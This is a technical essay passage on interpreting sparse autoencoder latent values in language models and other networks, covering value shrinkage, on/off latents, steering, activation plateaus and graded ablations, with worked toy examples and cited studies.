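SAE users have interpreted a latent's value in at least four ways: as the strength of a concept, as confidence that the concept is present, as a sign only that it is present, and as closeness to a location in activation space.

| Reading | Meaning of a low value | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Strength | Less of the same concept | Texts differ by degree, and more so the further apart their values are |
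| Confidence | Weaker evidence for the concept | False alarms become more common as values fall |
| Presence | The same as a high value | Replacing all positive values with one constant loses nothing |
| Closeness | A neighbouring case | Texts with low values concern something related, and another latent responds more strongly to them |

Most SAE users assume that a latent's value measures how strongly a concept is present, but *Position* (2025), which argues for using SAEs to discover unknown concepts, defines an interpretable feature by the presence or absence of a single concept. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) uses SAEs to test statistical hypotheses about collections of data. It also keeps only presence, and discards the size of the values because researchers don't yet understand it well.

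There is some mathematical support for reading a latent's value as confidence that a concept is present. If activations with and without the concept follow two Gaussian distributions with the same covariance, the log odds that the concept is present given an activation are exactly a dot product plus a constant, which is also the form of the encoder's formula before the ReLU. But these are the odds for an observer who sees the activation, and the network itself may not represent any uncertainty. An SAE is also trained to reconstruct activations, not to estimate odds, so its latents' values need not match the log odds.

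Confidence that a concept is present is also different from confidence in an answer. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) tested 24,576 latents from a middle layer of GPT-2 Small for correlation with whether the model was correct. Only 307 correlated significantly, and the strongest correlation was 0.238, which accounts for about 6 percent of the variance in correctness.

### Two activations with the same value

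The ring of eight latents shows how the strength and closeness readings can conflict. Suppose each template has length 1 and each bias is −0.707, so that a latent fires within 45 degrees of its own direction when the circle has radius 1. Let $r$ be the strength of the concept, with 1 as full strength, and $\theta$ the angle between the activation and the latent's direction. The latent's value is then

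$$z = r\cos\theta - 0.707$$

when this is positive. An activation at full strength, 22.5 degrees from the latent's direction, has the value 0.924 − 0.707 = 0.217. An activation exactly on the latent's direction with 92 percent of full strength has the same value. If the circle represents weekdays, the first activation could be halfway between two days and the second a slightly weak Wednesday.

| Activation | Latent at −45° | Latent at 0° | Latent at 45° |
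|---|---|---|---|
| Full strength, at 22.5° | 0 | 0.217 | 0.217 |
| 92% strength, at 0° | 0 | 0.217 | 0 |

The latent at 45 degrees distinguishes them. When two neighbouring latents are active, their values give two equations in two unknowns, so you can solve for both the strength and the angle. A neighbour at zero also limits the possible strengths and angles. If the latent at 0 degrees has the value 0.217 and both its neighbours are at zero, the angle must be within 5 degrees of zero and the strength between 92 and 93 percent.

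This works only if nothing else contributes to the plane of the circle. If an unrelated feature adds 0.1 to the dot product, a concept at 82 percent strength also produces 0.217, and the error may not be detectable from the neighbours.

Because of the threshold, a latent's value also isn't proportional to the concept's strength, even at a fixed angle. The largest possible value at full strength is 0.293, so an 8 percent drop in strength lowers it by 26 percent. At 70 percent strength, all eight latents are zero at every angle, although the concept is clearly present. A JumpReLU or TopK latent avoids this distortion while it is active, but it would still give both activations in the table a value of 0.924.

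### What weak values look like in text

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, tested how the meaning of a latent changes with its value. They trained TopK SAEs on four layers of SmolLM2 135M, a small open language model, and divided each latent's positive values into deciles. An evaluator saw five texts, four from one decile and one on which the latent was inactive, and had to pick out the text on which it was inactive. Random guessing would be right 20 percent of the time. Human evaluators averaged 65 percent over 56 latents, and 78 percent in the highest deciles. Accuracy was lower for low values but still clearly above chance.

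In a second test, the latent was active on all five texts, but one text came from a different activation decile. If a latent only indicates whether a feature is present, it should be impossible to pick out that text. If it measures how strongly the feature is present, the task should get easier as the deciles move apart, and a strong example among weak ones should be as easy to spot as a weak one among strong ones.

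The results didn't match either prediction. The language model Llama 3.1 70B found a text from the lowest decile among four from the highest in 51 percent of cases. It found a text from the highest decile among four from the lowest in only about 13 percent, which is worse than guessing. Paulo and Belrose conclude that most latents can't both be on/off and have a single meaning. They found no clear evidence of latents that measure a quantity on a simple scale, although they think some probably exist.

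The closeness reading could explain the asymmetry. Texts with high values would resemble one another because their activations lie near the centre of a region, while the activations of texts with low values would lie around its edge, in many different directions. A text from the edge would then stand out among four from the centre, but an evaluator shown one text from the centre and four from the edge would tend to pick the wrong one, because the text from the centre looks typical. Interference from unrelated features would produce the same pattern, because texts with low values would then have little in common.

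To separate these explanations, you have to look at the weak examples, which include both kinds. In Clarke and colleagues' study, two latents for phrases such as "some of" and "all of" both fired on the phrases in between, as the closeness reading predicts. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, describe a unit that fires inside Python code documentation in its top seven deciles, but in a wide range of texts unrelated to code in the lower deciles.

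### Labels from the strongest examples

A common way to label a latent is to list the tokens on which it has its highest values. *Understanding, Predicting, and Steering LLM Behavior via Representational Effective Theory* (2026) did this for 131,072 latents of GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model. Each label lists the five different tokens on which the latent had its highest values in about 83.5 million tokens of mathematical text. A latent active on 0.1 percent of those tokens would have about 83,500 activations, but its label would describe only five of them.

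Such a label can mislead someone who sees a low value, because they will naturally infer a small amount of the labelled concept. A Wednesday latent might have a low value on text about Tuesday, and the Python unit might have one on text that contains no code. Showing the labeller weaker examples doesn't always help. Quirke and colleagues drew examples from every decile, and the automatic label for the Python unit still described only symbols used in code.

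A value can also be low because another latent has taken over part of the concept. *Toy Models of Feature Absorption in SAEs* demonstrated this with artificial features that occur together. Suppose the features "animal" and "dog" have perpendicular directions, and a text contains "animal" at strength 1 and "dog" at strength 0.6. An SAE with one latent along each direction would use values of 1 and 0.6, for a total of 1.6. If the "dog" latent instead points halfway between the two directions, a value of 0.85 accounts for all of "dog" and part of "animal". The value of the "animal" latent then falls to 0.4, and the total falls to 1.25.

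The sparsity penalty therefore favours the second arrangement, in which the value of the "animal" latent falls as the text becomes more about dogs, reaching zero when "animal" and "dog" are equally strong. Its value is the part of the strength of "animal" that the "dog" latent doesn't account for, rather than the full strength of "animal" or closeness to typical animals.

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, found more misleading zeros in a toy model with known features. In a well-trained SAE, 2 of 22 features were matched to a latent that never fired when the feature was present, compared with 17 in a poorly trained one. Bal traces the failures in good SAEs to pairs of features that point in opposite directions. The matching ignored the sign of the cosine, so a feature could be matched to a latent that fires only for its opposite. These two cases therefore reflect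 how researchers match latents to features as much as the latents themselves.

### How the sparsity penalty shrinks values

Suppose that one feature is present with strength $g$, and that a latent has exactly the right direction. With the standard loss, the best value $a$ minimises

$$(g-a)^2 + \lambda a$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $a = g - \lambda/2$. In the example at the start, a latent value of 5 reconstructed the activation perfectly, with a loss of 0.5. Lowering the value to 4.95 introduces a small error but reduces the loss to 0.4975.

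The penalty subtracts the same amount from every value, so weak features lose the largest share. *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs* derives this result for a loss that divides the reconstruction error by the number of dimensions $d$, which changes the amount to $\lambda d/2$. For the paper's SAEs, trained on Pythia-70m with $d = 512$ and $\lambda = 0.002$, the amount is 0.512. A feature of strength 0.5 would have the value 0, one of strength 1 would have 0.488, and one of strength 2 would have 1.488, so doubling the strength from 1 to 2 would roughly triple the value.

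In this simple case, shrinkage preserves the order of a latent's values, and a researcher could correct it by adding the constant back. In Pythia, reconstructions in every layer but the last averaged less than 90 percent of the length of the original activations. Learning a new scale for each latent, without changing when it fires, removed 6 percent of the reconstruction error and 16 percent of the damage to the model's predictions. Weaker latents needed to be scaled up more, as the formula predicts, but so did latents that fired often, which the formula does not explain.

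Bal used the toy model to check whether the errors lie in the values or in the choice of active latents. Bal held the active latents fixed and recalculated the best values. In the penalised SAE, values rose by 22.5 percent, which closed 91.2 percent of the gap in reconstruction. In a TopK SAE, they changed by only 0.05 percent. At least in this toy model, the penalised SAE's active latents were adequate, but their values were too low.

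Several designs avoid shrinkage. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024) use one part of the encoder to select the active latents and another to estimate their values. Chaudhry, Yano and Monod (*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, 2026) keep a penalty but weaken it for latents that are consistently active. They note that TopK also avoids shrinkage but makes it more likely that some latents never fire.

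Removing the penalty has another drawback, because the penalty helps determine the values. Suppose an activation extends 10 units along some direction. One latent with that direction can reconstruct it with a value of 10. Two latents at 60 degrees on either side of that direction can also reconstruct it with a value of 10 each, since their sideways components cancel. The penalty is lower for the single latent, but a TopK SAE that can activate both latents has the same reconstruction loss with either solution.

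*Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that the value of a latent along the direction in which GPT-2's activations vary most depended largely on which dictionary the training run happened to find. TopK SAEs trained from different random starting weights shared only 6.4 percent of their top 50 latents on average. Adding a penalty on the values raised this to 94.9 percent, while sparsity and reconstruction error hardly changed.

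### Forcing latents to be on or off

If values only show whether a feature is present, replacing them with 0 and 1 should lose little information. *Interpretability as Compression* (2024) allows a rough estimate of the loss. It stores each value with 7 bits and separately counts the bits that identify the active latent. Identifying one latent out of 131,072 takes 17 bits, so the value makes up 7 of the 24 bits, or about 30 percent, of the description.

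Quirke and colleagues trained SAEs and related networks under this restriction. After a TopK step, their encoder replaces every positive value with 1. This function has no useful slope for training, so they used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. Most of their results concern skip-transcoders, which have the same kind of latents but predict the output of a block of neurons from its input, with an extra linear path.

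A language model described each latent from examples and then predicted from the description where the latent would fire. With 32 active latents on SmolLM2-1.7B, predictions for the on/off version had an F1 score of 0.880 for judging a highlighted token and 0.839 for judging a whole passage. Predictions for the version with ordinary values scored 0.779 and 0.670 on the same tasks.

However, the on/off version explained less of the variance and damaged the model's predictions more when Quirke and colleagues inserted it into the model. Some of its latents also fired extremely often. In one layer of SmolLM2-135M, the most frequent fired on more than half of all tokens, while no latent with ordinary values fired on more than 10 percent. These frequent latents were hard to interpret. When the researchers weighted the scores by how often each latent fired, the on/off version often did worse than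 the ordinary one on this smaller model. It kept its advantage on the 1.7B model, but they trained each version only once at that size.

Quirke and colleagues suggest that the information in weak values had moved into the frequent latents. They take this as support for the idea that no method can fully remove multiple meanings from a network's activations.

A simpler possibility, which Quirke and colleagues didn't test, is that the frequent latents are binary digits of graded features. Suppose the model represents a quantity from 0 to 7 along one direction. Three on/off latents can encode it as a binary number if their decoder vectors have lengths 4, 2 and 1. If all eight amounts are equally common, each latent fires half the time, and the one with the shortest vector fires for 1, 3, 5 and 7, which have no shared meaning that a reader would recognise. The transcoders could have used such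 a code because their decoder vectors were allowed to vary in length. If they did, the failure would lie in the on/off restriction. Quirke and colleagues propose mixing on/off and graded latents in future work.

Restricting latents to 0 and 1 doesn't always make them fire too often. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also used this restriction, but added a penalty on the information each latent carries across a batch of activations. A latent that fires on a share $p$ of the batch incurs a penalty proportional to $-p\log_2 p$, which is largest when $p$ is about 37 percent and small when the latent is rare. A second penalty discourages latents from firing together. They report that their method produced no overly frequent latents, and more interpretable latents than the methods they compared it with.

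An on/off code may also be enough for some uses and not for others. Quirke and colleagues tested how well a few latents could classify texts by concept. After further training, the on/off version scored higher than the ordinary one in three of four layers (67.8 to 60.4 in layer 9, for example) but lower in the first (64.0 to 69.1). *On Learning Expand-and-Sparsify Representations* (2026) studied sparse codes outside language models and found a similar difference between tasks. Keeping only which units were active lowered classification accuracy by less than 0.4 percentage points. When the task was to predict a quantity, it lowered $R^2$ slightly but consistently, by 0.010 to 0.038.

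### Replacing values with two averages

Training a new on/off dictionary changes the latents as well as their values, so a more direct test keeps the units and replaces only their values. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, using small models of Python code trained with most weights set to zero. They first isolated the few units that each model needs for simple tasks, such as closing a string with the right quotation mark.

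One experiment gradually turned each unit into a switch between two levels and measured how well the model still did the task. The levels started as the averages of the unit's values below and above a chosen threshold. The model often still did well, although the results were noisy. The units belong to the model itself and aren't SAE latents, so the test shows that networks can often do simple tasks without graded values, but not that SAE values are unnecessary.

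Some units take more than two values. One takes three, for positions outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The model computes this value by averaging the output of an opening-bracket detector over all the tokens so far. A later step applies a threshold to the value, which determines whether the model closes one bracket or two.

The value therefore measures the density of opening brackets, which indicates depth only if the lists have similar lengths. Two brackets among 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, but two among 40 give 0.05, which is less than the 0.1 given by one bracket among 10. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues correctly predicted from this mechanism that the model would make mistakes on long lists. Similarly capable models with ordinary weights made the same mistakes. The model does use this value, but "nesting depth" is only an approximate name for it.

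### A value that encodes order

A toy transformer provides a case in which reducing values to presence would erase the answer. *Order by Scale* describes a small model that has to store two items in one activation and then output them in the right order. It has no separate feature for order. Instead, it adds the two items' vectors with different weights, as in this simplified version:

$$x_{AB} = 0.6\,v_A + 0.4\,v_B \qquad x_{BA} = 0.4\,v_A + 0.6\,v_B$$

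Both activations contain the same two items, so a list of what is present can't distinguish "A, then B" from "B, then A".

*Sparse Autoencoders Can Learn Graded Latents for Relational Composition* (ICML 2026) trained SAEs on this model. In one SAE, the value of one latent correlated at 0.807 with how much more the model attended to the first item than to the second. For 98 percent of the latents, the correlation was below 0.004 in absolute value. Scaling that single latent made the model swap 49.8 percent of all outputs, or 77.8 percent of those where the latent was active. Since scaling can't change a value of zero, the two figures imply that the latent was active on about 64 percent of inputs.

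The intervention is good evidence that the model uses the information in this value, and that an SAE can learn a graded latent when the model uses a graded code. But the model is tiny and does one artificial task, and *Order by Scale* leaves the search for similar codes in language models to future work. The latent also fits the strength reading only loosely, because its value measures the balance between two items. A larger value means the first item has more weight relative to the second, not that either is more strongly present.

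## What happens when a latent is turned up or down

Researchers can test what a latent's value means by steering, which means changing the value during a forward pass and observing the model's output. If the value measures the strength of a concept, a higher value should produce more of that concept. If it measures closeness to a point on a curve, a higher value should move the activation towards that point, and the result will depend on where the activation started.

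### Adding, clamping and ablating

The three common operations all move the activation $x$ along the latent's decoder direction $d_i$. They differ in how far they move it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{add:} \quad & x' = x + c\,d_i\\
\text{clamp:} \quad & x' = x + (c - z_i)\,d_i\\
\text{ablate by a fraction } t\text{:} \quad & x' = x - t\,z_i\,d_i
\end{aligned}$$

Adding moves every activation by the same amount. Clamping sets the latent's value to $c$, whatever it was before. Ablating removes a fraction of the current value, so it does nothing where the latent is inactive. If a latent has the value 5, clamping it to 8 adds 3, and ablating it by 40 percent removes 2.

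A latent's natural range runs from zero to the highest value it reaches on ordinary text. Some demonstrations go far beyond this range, as when Templeton and colleagues clamped their Golden Gate Bridge latent at ten times its maximum and Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. *Calibrating Lightweight Sparse Autoencoder Feature Steering* (2025) sets the strength in proportion to the average non-zero value of a model's latents, so that the same setting means roughly the same thing in different models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers measured strength in units of the typical size of an activation. For each of 40 latents, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and kept the highest one at which the model's incoherence score was no more than 10 percent. This method finds the largest usable effect but doesn't test whether half the strength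 has half the effect.

On the strength reading, equal steps in a latent's value should produce equal steps in the amount of the concept, within the natural range. Probabilities are a poor measure of that amount, however. Suppose each unit of a latent adds 2 to the log odds that the next word is about the sea, starting from −4. The log odds rise in proportion to the latent's value, but over four units the probability goes from 2 percent to 12, 50, 88 and 98 percent. This looks like a switch only because the model converts its raw scores for each token, called logits, into probabilities.

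Taimeskhanov and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, derived a similar curve for a simplified language model. The concept's average log odds rise with steering strength, and the curve flattens at both ends. According to the summary in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), the curve has the S shape of a tanh function once the strength axis is adjusted for the context. The same strength can therefore fall on the flat part of the curve for one prompt and the steep part for another. The probability of a single word can also rise and then fall, because words tied more closely to the concept overtake it. As strength increases without limit, all the probability goes to the most closely tied words, which would look like repetition in generated text.

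### A quarter turn on a circle

Changing a latent has a different effect if the activations lie on a curve. For example, if an activation is at 0 degrees on a circle of radius 1, so $x = (1, 0)$, and the latent's direction is 90 degrees away, at $(0, 1)$, then adding $c$ units of the latent gives $(1, c)$.

| Units added | Angle of the new point | Degrees short of the target | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
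| 0 | 0° | 90° | 1 |
| 0.5 | 27° | 63° | 1.12 |
| 1 | 45° | 45° | 1.41 |
| 3 | 72° | 18° | 3.16 |
| 10 | 84° | 6° | 10.05 |

The first coordinate stays at 1, so the point's angle approaches the target but never reaches it. Even the smallest addition moves the point off the circle. The first unit added mostly turns the activation, and later units mostly lengthen it.

The meaning of $(1, 1)$ depends on the account. In the sparse-sum account, the point has two features at full strength. If the circle represents a single two-dimensional feature, no activation has two angles at once, so the point is either halfway between the two values or something the model doesn't normally encounter. The ring of eight latents from earlier would encode it as 1.41 units of the 45-degree latent. If someone reached this point by adding a unit of the 90-degree latent, that latent would therefore be inactive when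 they encoded the result.

Leaving the circle may do little harm if the circle widens with intensity, as Engels and colleagues found for weekdays. A length of 1.41 could then represent a day that is more strongly present. But if the length keeps increasing, the activation must eventually leave the cone of ordinary activations too.

When the target direction is more than 90 degrees from the activation, geometry alone produces an S-shaped response. On the idealised weekday circle, Monday and Thursday are 154 degrees apart. Starting from Monday, adding 0.45 units of the Thursday direction turns the activation by 18 degrees. The next two steps of the same size turn it by 46 degrees each, and the fourth by 18. After two steps, the activation has shrunk to 43 percent of its original length. Even if a model's output changed in proportion to the angle, the model would still seem to respond slowly,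 then quickly, then slowly again.

Ablation also rotates the activation. The ring of eight represents a point at 20 degrees with 0.60 units of the 0-degree latent and 0.48 of the 45-degree latent. Halving the 0-degree latent moves the point to 28 degrees and reduces its length to 0.73. Removing that latent entirely leaves a point at 45 degrees with a length of 0.48. A researcher who ablated a Wednesday latent might expect the model to mention weekdays less, but get a weak representation of Thursday instead.

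### Activation plateaus

These calculations cover only the activation, not how later layers respond to it. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Stefan Heimersheim and Jake Mendel (2024) rotated activations in an early layer of GPT-2 Small and measured the change in the model's predictions. For activations from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40 degrees, a flat stretch that Heimersheim and Mendel call an activation plateau. For random vectors with the same mean and covariance as real activations, the predictions changed immediately.

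Adding a vector at right angles to an activation turns the activation by 22 degrees if the vector is 0.4 times as long, and by 37 degrees if it is 0.75 times as long. If the OpenAI study's latents pointed in random directions and its model had plateaus as wide as GPT-2's, even the highest strengths would have had almost no effect. So either the latents must have more effect than random directions, or that model's plateaus must be narrower than GPT-2's.

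Heimersheim proposes error correction as the explanation. A network that computes with features in superposition must suppress the false readings that superposition causes. A random rotation spreads a little noise over thousands of features, so each reading stays below its threshold. A change concentrated on a few features should cross a threshold sooner. In the experiments, rotating an activation towards another real activation did change the network's predictions sooner than rotating it in a random direction.

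This second result is now less certain. In *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, Lee and Heimersheim (2024) introduced a better baseline, which Heimersheim now thinks may explain much of the difference. They also found that directions from sparser SAEs had more influence on the output, so the size of a latent's effect depends partly on the SAE's training.

Plateaus, where the output stays nearly constant as an activation changes, don't require superposition. Many slightly different texts have the same likely next word, so a model that predicts well has to produce similar outputs from their activations. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) reports that models with random weights have no stable regions. The regions appear during training, and their borders get sharper with more training and in larger models. *Activation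 plateaus: Where and how they emerge* (Shinkle and Heimersheim, 2025) describes the same pattern. When one text's activation is gradually changed into another's, the output can stay nearly constant for most of the way and then change suddenly.

A plateau alone can't tell us whether the network treats latents' directions as special. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this by comparing single directions with mixtures of two. Let $a_0$ and $b_0$ be the amounts of two directions that each, on their own, push the model's response past a set threshold. For mixtures that just reach the threshold, they fitted the exponent $p$ in

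$$\left(\frac{a}{a_0}\right)^p + \left(\frac{b}{b_0}\right)^p = 1$$

When $p = 2$, a mixture works as well as a single direction of the same size. When $p$ is larger, single directions work better than mixtures, as we would expect if each feature had its own threshold. The average $p$ was 2.28 for the 33 most active latents of an SAE at layer 2 of Gemma-2-9B, compared with averages of 2.03 to 2.05 for random directions and other controls.

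The difference is consistent but small. At $p = 2.28$, an even mixture of two equally sensitive directions has to be about 4 percent larger than either direction alone to have the same effect, compared with 41 percent if the thresholds were fully separate. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that imprecise directions lower the estimated exponent. In a toy network with known features, it fell from 3–3.4 to 2.3–2.6 when the test directions had a cosine of about 0.8 with the true ones. They also say the results could be explained without global feature directions, if activations lie on a manifold and later layers push small departures back onto it.

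Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, looked for thresholds along directions with a known meaning. They rotated activations in Llama 3.1 8B from English towards Chinese and measured how fast a later layer's activation moved. It moved slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. In the first slow stretch, called a basin, the model's next token was English, and in the second it was Chinese.

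For each activation, the researchers then chose a steering strength that moved it to the slowest point of the next basin. On web text, this raised the share of Chinese tokens to 77.9 percent, compared with 74.8 percent for the best fixed strength. An ideal choice for each token would have reached 82.4 percent. Basins therefore help to explain why one strength doesn't suit every activation, although the gain is modest. The study used vectors computed from the average activations for each language, not SAE latents. Language is also a poor test of graded effects, because a character can't be partly Chinese and partly English.

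The best evidence against a proportional response to latents themselves comes from comparing the effects of removing a latent and doubling it. Both changes move the activation the same distance, in opposite directions, so a proportional response would make their effects equal in size. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lindsey found removal affected the model's performance much more. This could happen if the feature is on/off, or if the latent lies on a curve. In the second case, when the activation already points close to the latent's direction, doubling the latent mostly lengthens the activation, while removing it can change the activation's angle or leave almost nothing.

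### The argument that activation space is spiky

If every activation is a sum of a few features, most of activation space should be empty. With eight features in three dimensions and exactly two present at a time, each of the 28 pairs spans a plane through the origin, and every activation lies in one of those planes. A real model might have about 100 features present out of many thousands, so its activations would lie in many intersecting subspaces, each with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. Some interpretability researchers call such a space spiky.

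Moving in an arbitrary direction takes an activation out of these slices almost immediately. Turning up a latent that matches a feature is safer, since an activation with 101 features instead of 100 is still ordinary. The sparse-sum account therefore gives a reason to steer with latents rather than arbitrary directions, as long as the latents' values stay within their natural range. A latent that covers one stretch of a curve lacks this advantage, because in the circle example even the smallest addition moved the activation out of the occupied set.

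Some observations fit the argument poorly. If most features are absent from most texts, the dot product with a feature's direction should usually be small, reflecting only interference. But researchers who use these dot products as detectors typically see sizeable values on most tokens. The detectors may be picking up several features at once, or features that are less sparse than the argument requires. Plateaus are also puzzling, because a model's output changes little even when its activations are rotated far into space that should be empty.

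Adding up a few latents also doesn't guarantee a natural activation. Giglemiani and colleagues built artificial activations from SAE latents and found that the plateaus around them were less pronounced than those around real ones. Which latents occur together, and how their directions relate, may matter as much as how many there are. Finlayson and colleagues found a similar difference with artificial activations that matched the statistics of real ones. Two of these usually shared a single basin, while two real activations usually had a stretch of rapid change between them.

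### Graded ablations in a model of 3D shapes

The most detailed record of what happens as a latent is gradually turned down comes from a network for 3D objects rather than a language model. In *Features Emerge as Discrete States*, Miao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied Dora-VAE, which compresses a 3D object into 4,096 vectors and rebuilds the object from them. Each vector belongs to one point sampled from the object. They trained an SAE with 512 latents on these vectors, allowing about eight active latents per vector.

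Most latents carried information about position along one axis. A typical latent was active in one band of space, or in several stripes, and inactive elsewhere. The researchers had expected latents whose value grows along the axis, because three such latents could specify any position.

Miao and colleagues picked 16 latents for each of 53,000 objects and removed each latent in steps of 5 percent, for a total of 848,000 graded ablations. They measured the squared error of the rebuilt object at every step. The error typically stayed almost flat at first, then rose quickly and flattened again. The rise was sharper for latents whose complete removal did more damage. In one example, parts of an object vanished and reappeared elsewhere without passing through the positions in between. Miao and colleagues conclude that the model's features approximate discrete states.

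The S-shaped curves are weaker evidence than they look. Squared error starts flat even when the output changes at a constant rate, since half the change produces only a quarter of the error. The curve also flattens at the end if the output has a limit. Dora-VAE's decoder predicts the probability that each point in space is inside the object, so the error at each point has a maximum. Suppose that removing a latent lowers the log odds for a point inside the object at a constant rate from 4 to −4. The squared error still follows an S-shaped curve, covering 1, 26 and 80 percent of its total rise at a quarter, half and three quarters of the way.

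Another possible explanation for the jumps in position is that the SAE tiled a continuous curve. At the centre of its tile, a latent can account for nearly all of an activation's position on the curve. Ablating the latent shrinks that part of the activation without rotating it, so the decoder never receives the intermediate positions. We would expect such a straight path across the curve to make an object part fade in one place and appear in another. Testing whether the positions are continuous would require moving the activation along the curve itself.

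Some of Miao and colleagues' own results favour tiling. They trained ten SAEs of each size on different parts of the data and matched their latents. The average cosine similarity between matched latents was about 0.42 for SAEs with 256 latents, 0.30 for 512 and 0.21 for 1,024. If the model had a fixed set of discrete positions, larger SAEs should still find that set. Miao and colleagues suspect the agreement falls because there are many ways to tile the positional information.

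The stripes may also come from the model's input. Dora-VAE receives a positional encoding of each point instead of its bare coordinates. In most networks, this encoding is a set of sine and cosine waves of the coordinates at several frequencies. A ReLU-style latent that responds only near the top of such a wave is active in evenly spaced stripes, even though the wave is smooth. Miao and colleagues compare the stripes to positional encoding but attribute them to the model rather than its input. Training an SAE on a version of the network without this encoding would help show whether the encoding causes the stripes.

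Miao and colleagues offer an explanation for why a network might prefer discrete features. During training, the signal that adjusts a feature's direction is proportional to how strongly the feature is present. Inputs where the feature is weak contribute little, so the direction gradually specialises in the inputs where the feature is strongest. This could turn a feature that measures degree into a detector for one region, but they didn't test the explanation by following features through training.

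Miao and colleagues checked for one kind of SAE artefact. The jump came near the halfway point in the most damaging ablations and earlier or later in weaker ones, depending on the latent. Total damage explained about 18 percent of the variation in where the jump fell, compared with about 5 percent for the latent's average value and about 2 percent for the share of vectors on which it was active. They infer that the shift arises in the model and not in the SAE. The check concerns only the position of the jump and does not test whether tiling produced the states.

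The latents are still meaningful, because the model uses what they add. When Miao and colleagues replaced one position latent with an equal amount of another, parts of the object moved to the second latent's region and kept their form. It is doubtful, however, whether a latent behaving like a switch shows that the feature itself is a switch.

### Single latents as controls for language models

Language models also usually show a threshold when a latent is turned up. *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models* (2026) reports that small boosts to a latent hardly change the text, while large ones turn it into nonsense or repetition. The threshold differs considerably between latents, so the researchers calibrated each one by looking for the boost at which a judge gave the model's first attempts an average score of 30 out of 100. Few individual responses scored near 30,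 because most stayed on topic or derailed completely. A smooth curve of average scores would hide this split, since a higher boost would make more responses derail rather than make each one drift a little further.

A latent may have a graded effect on each token even when whole responses split into good and derailed ones. A model generates each token based on the earlier ones, so one steered token can derail the rest of the response. If a boost gives each token a 0.1 percent chance of doing this, a response of 100 tokens derails about 10 percent of the time. A chance of 1 percent raises this to 63 percent, and 3 percent to 95 percent. Because small changes in the chance per token can greatly change how often whole responses derail, tests of whether a latent's effect is graded should use the logits for a single token.

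Most studies of latents as controls test how useful they are, which is a separate matter. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, compared SAEs with other ways of making Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B write about a given concept. For each of four layers, they took 500 concepts from published descriptions of SAE latents. A language model scored every steered response 0, 1 or 2 on each of three criteria: including the concept, answering the instruction and fluency.

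The final score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so scores of 2, 2 and 1 give 1.5. If any score is zero, the final score is zero, as when a fluent and relevant response never mentions the concept. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning. SAE latents did worse than a simple vector, the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it.

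Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, partly overturned this result. When they chose and labelled latents with a supervised procedure, SAEs performed nearly as well on the same benchmark as LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that needs relatively little compute. Much of the earlier failure therefore seems to have come from how the latents were chosen and labelled.

An SAE's design makes mismatches between a latent's label and its steering effect likely. People write labels from the texts that match a latent's template, but steering uses only its decoder direction, which can differ from the template. Even when the two agree, a latent that detects a topic may have little influence on whether the model writes about it. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Arad and colleagues that separates latents that mainly capture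 input patterns from latents with a recognisable effect on the output.

### A wrong label or an uneven response

AxBench doesn't show whether a latent's effect grows in proportion to its strength, because Wu and colleagues tried several strengths for each concept and reported the score at the best one. A latent labelled "sea" would score badly if it made the model write about ships rather than the sea, even if the amount of writing about ships rose in exact proportion to the latent's value. Another latent could earn full marks despite doing nothing up to some strength and then filling the response with the sea. Jørgensen and Hansen's improvement on the benchmark has the same limit. It shows that better labels help, but not that the response is proportional.

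A latent's effect may also change with the context. Hoang and colleagues tested this with three types of SAE at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. They removed the same latent in up to 64 contexts and compared the resulting changes in the logits. If a latent has one fixed effect, the changes should all point in nearly the same direction, even if some are larger than others.

Among latents selected for their role in recalling which country a city is in, 10,632 had enough data for the analysis, and only 25 of them had a single consistent direction of effect. In 14 percent of cases for the standard SAE, and 30 to 36 percent for the other two types, the changes had some simpler structure, usually spread over several directions. Most of the rest had no structure that the method could identify.

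Latents involved in operations such as copying a word or applying a rule from the prompt were even less consistent. Of 239 selections across four tasks, only three had a single direction. Removing nine of these latents together still lowered accuracy on one task from 100 to 18 percent, while removing nine others with similar activity left it at 94 percent on average. Hoang and colleagues point out that a latent for copying should raise the logit for "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another, so its effect on the vocabulary can change completely while its function stays the same.

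Adding a latent's direction would also have inconsistent effects if the activations lay on a circle. On a circle of radius one, adding one unit of the 90-degree direction turns an activation at 0 degrees 45 degrees anticlockwise, turns one at 180 degrees 45 degrees clockwise, and only lengthens one at 90 degrees. But inconsistent effects don't favour curves over sparse sums, because later layers are nonlinear and can respond differently to the same vector in different contexts.

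Hoang and colleagues' results are evidence about whether a direction has the same effect everywhere, but not about whether its effect is graded. They always removed the latent completely, and they compared only the directions of the logit changes, after scaling them to the same length. A latent could have a different effect in every context and still act in proportion to its value within each one. The toy transformer that stores order in the sizes of its values shows that a network can use a graded latent, but we can't learn how often language models do so from benchmarks that report one strength per latent.

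## Steering along a curve and along a straight line

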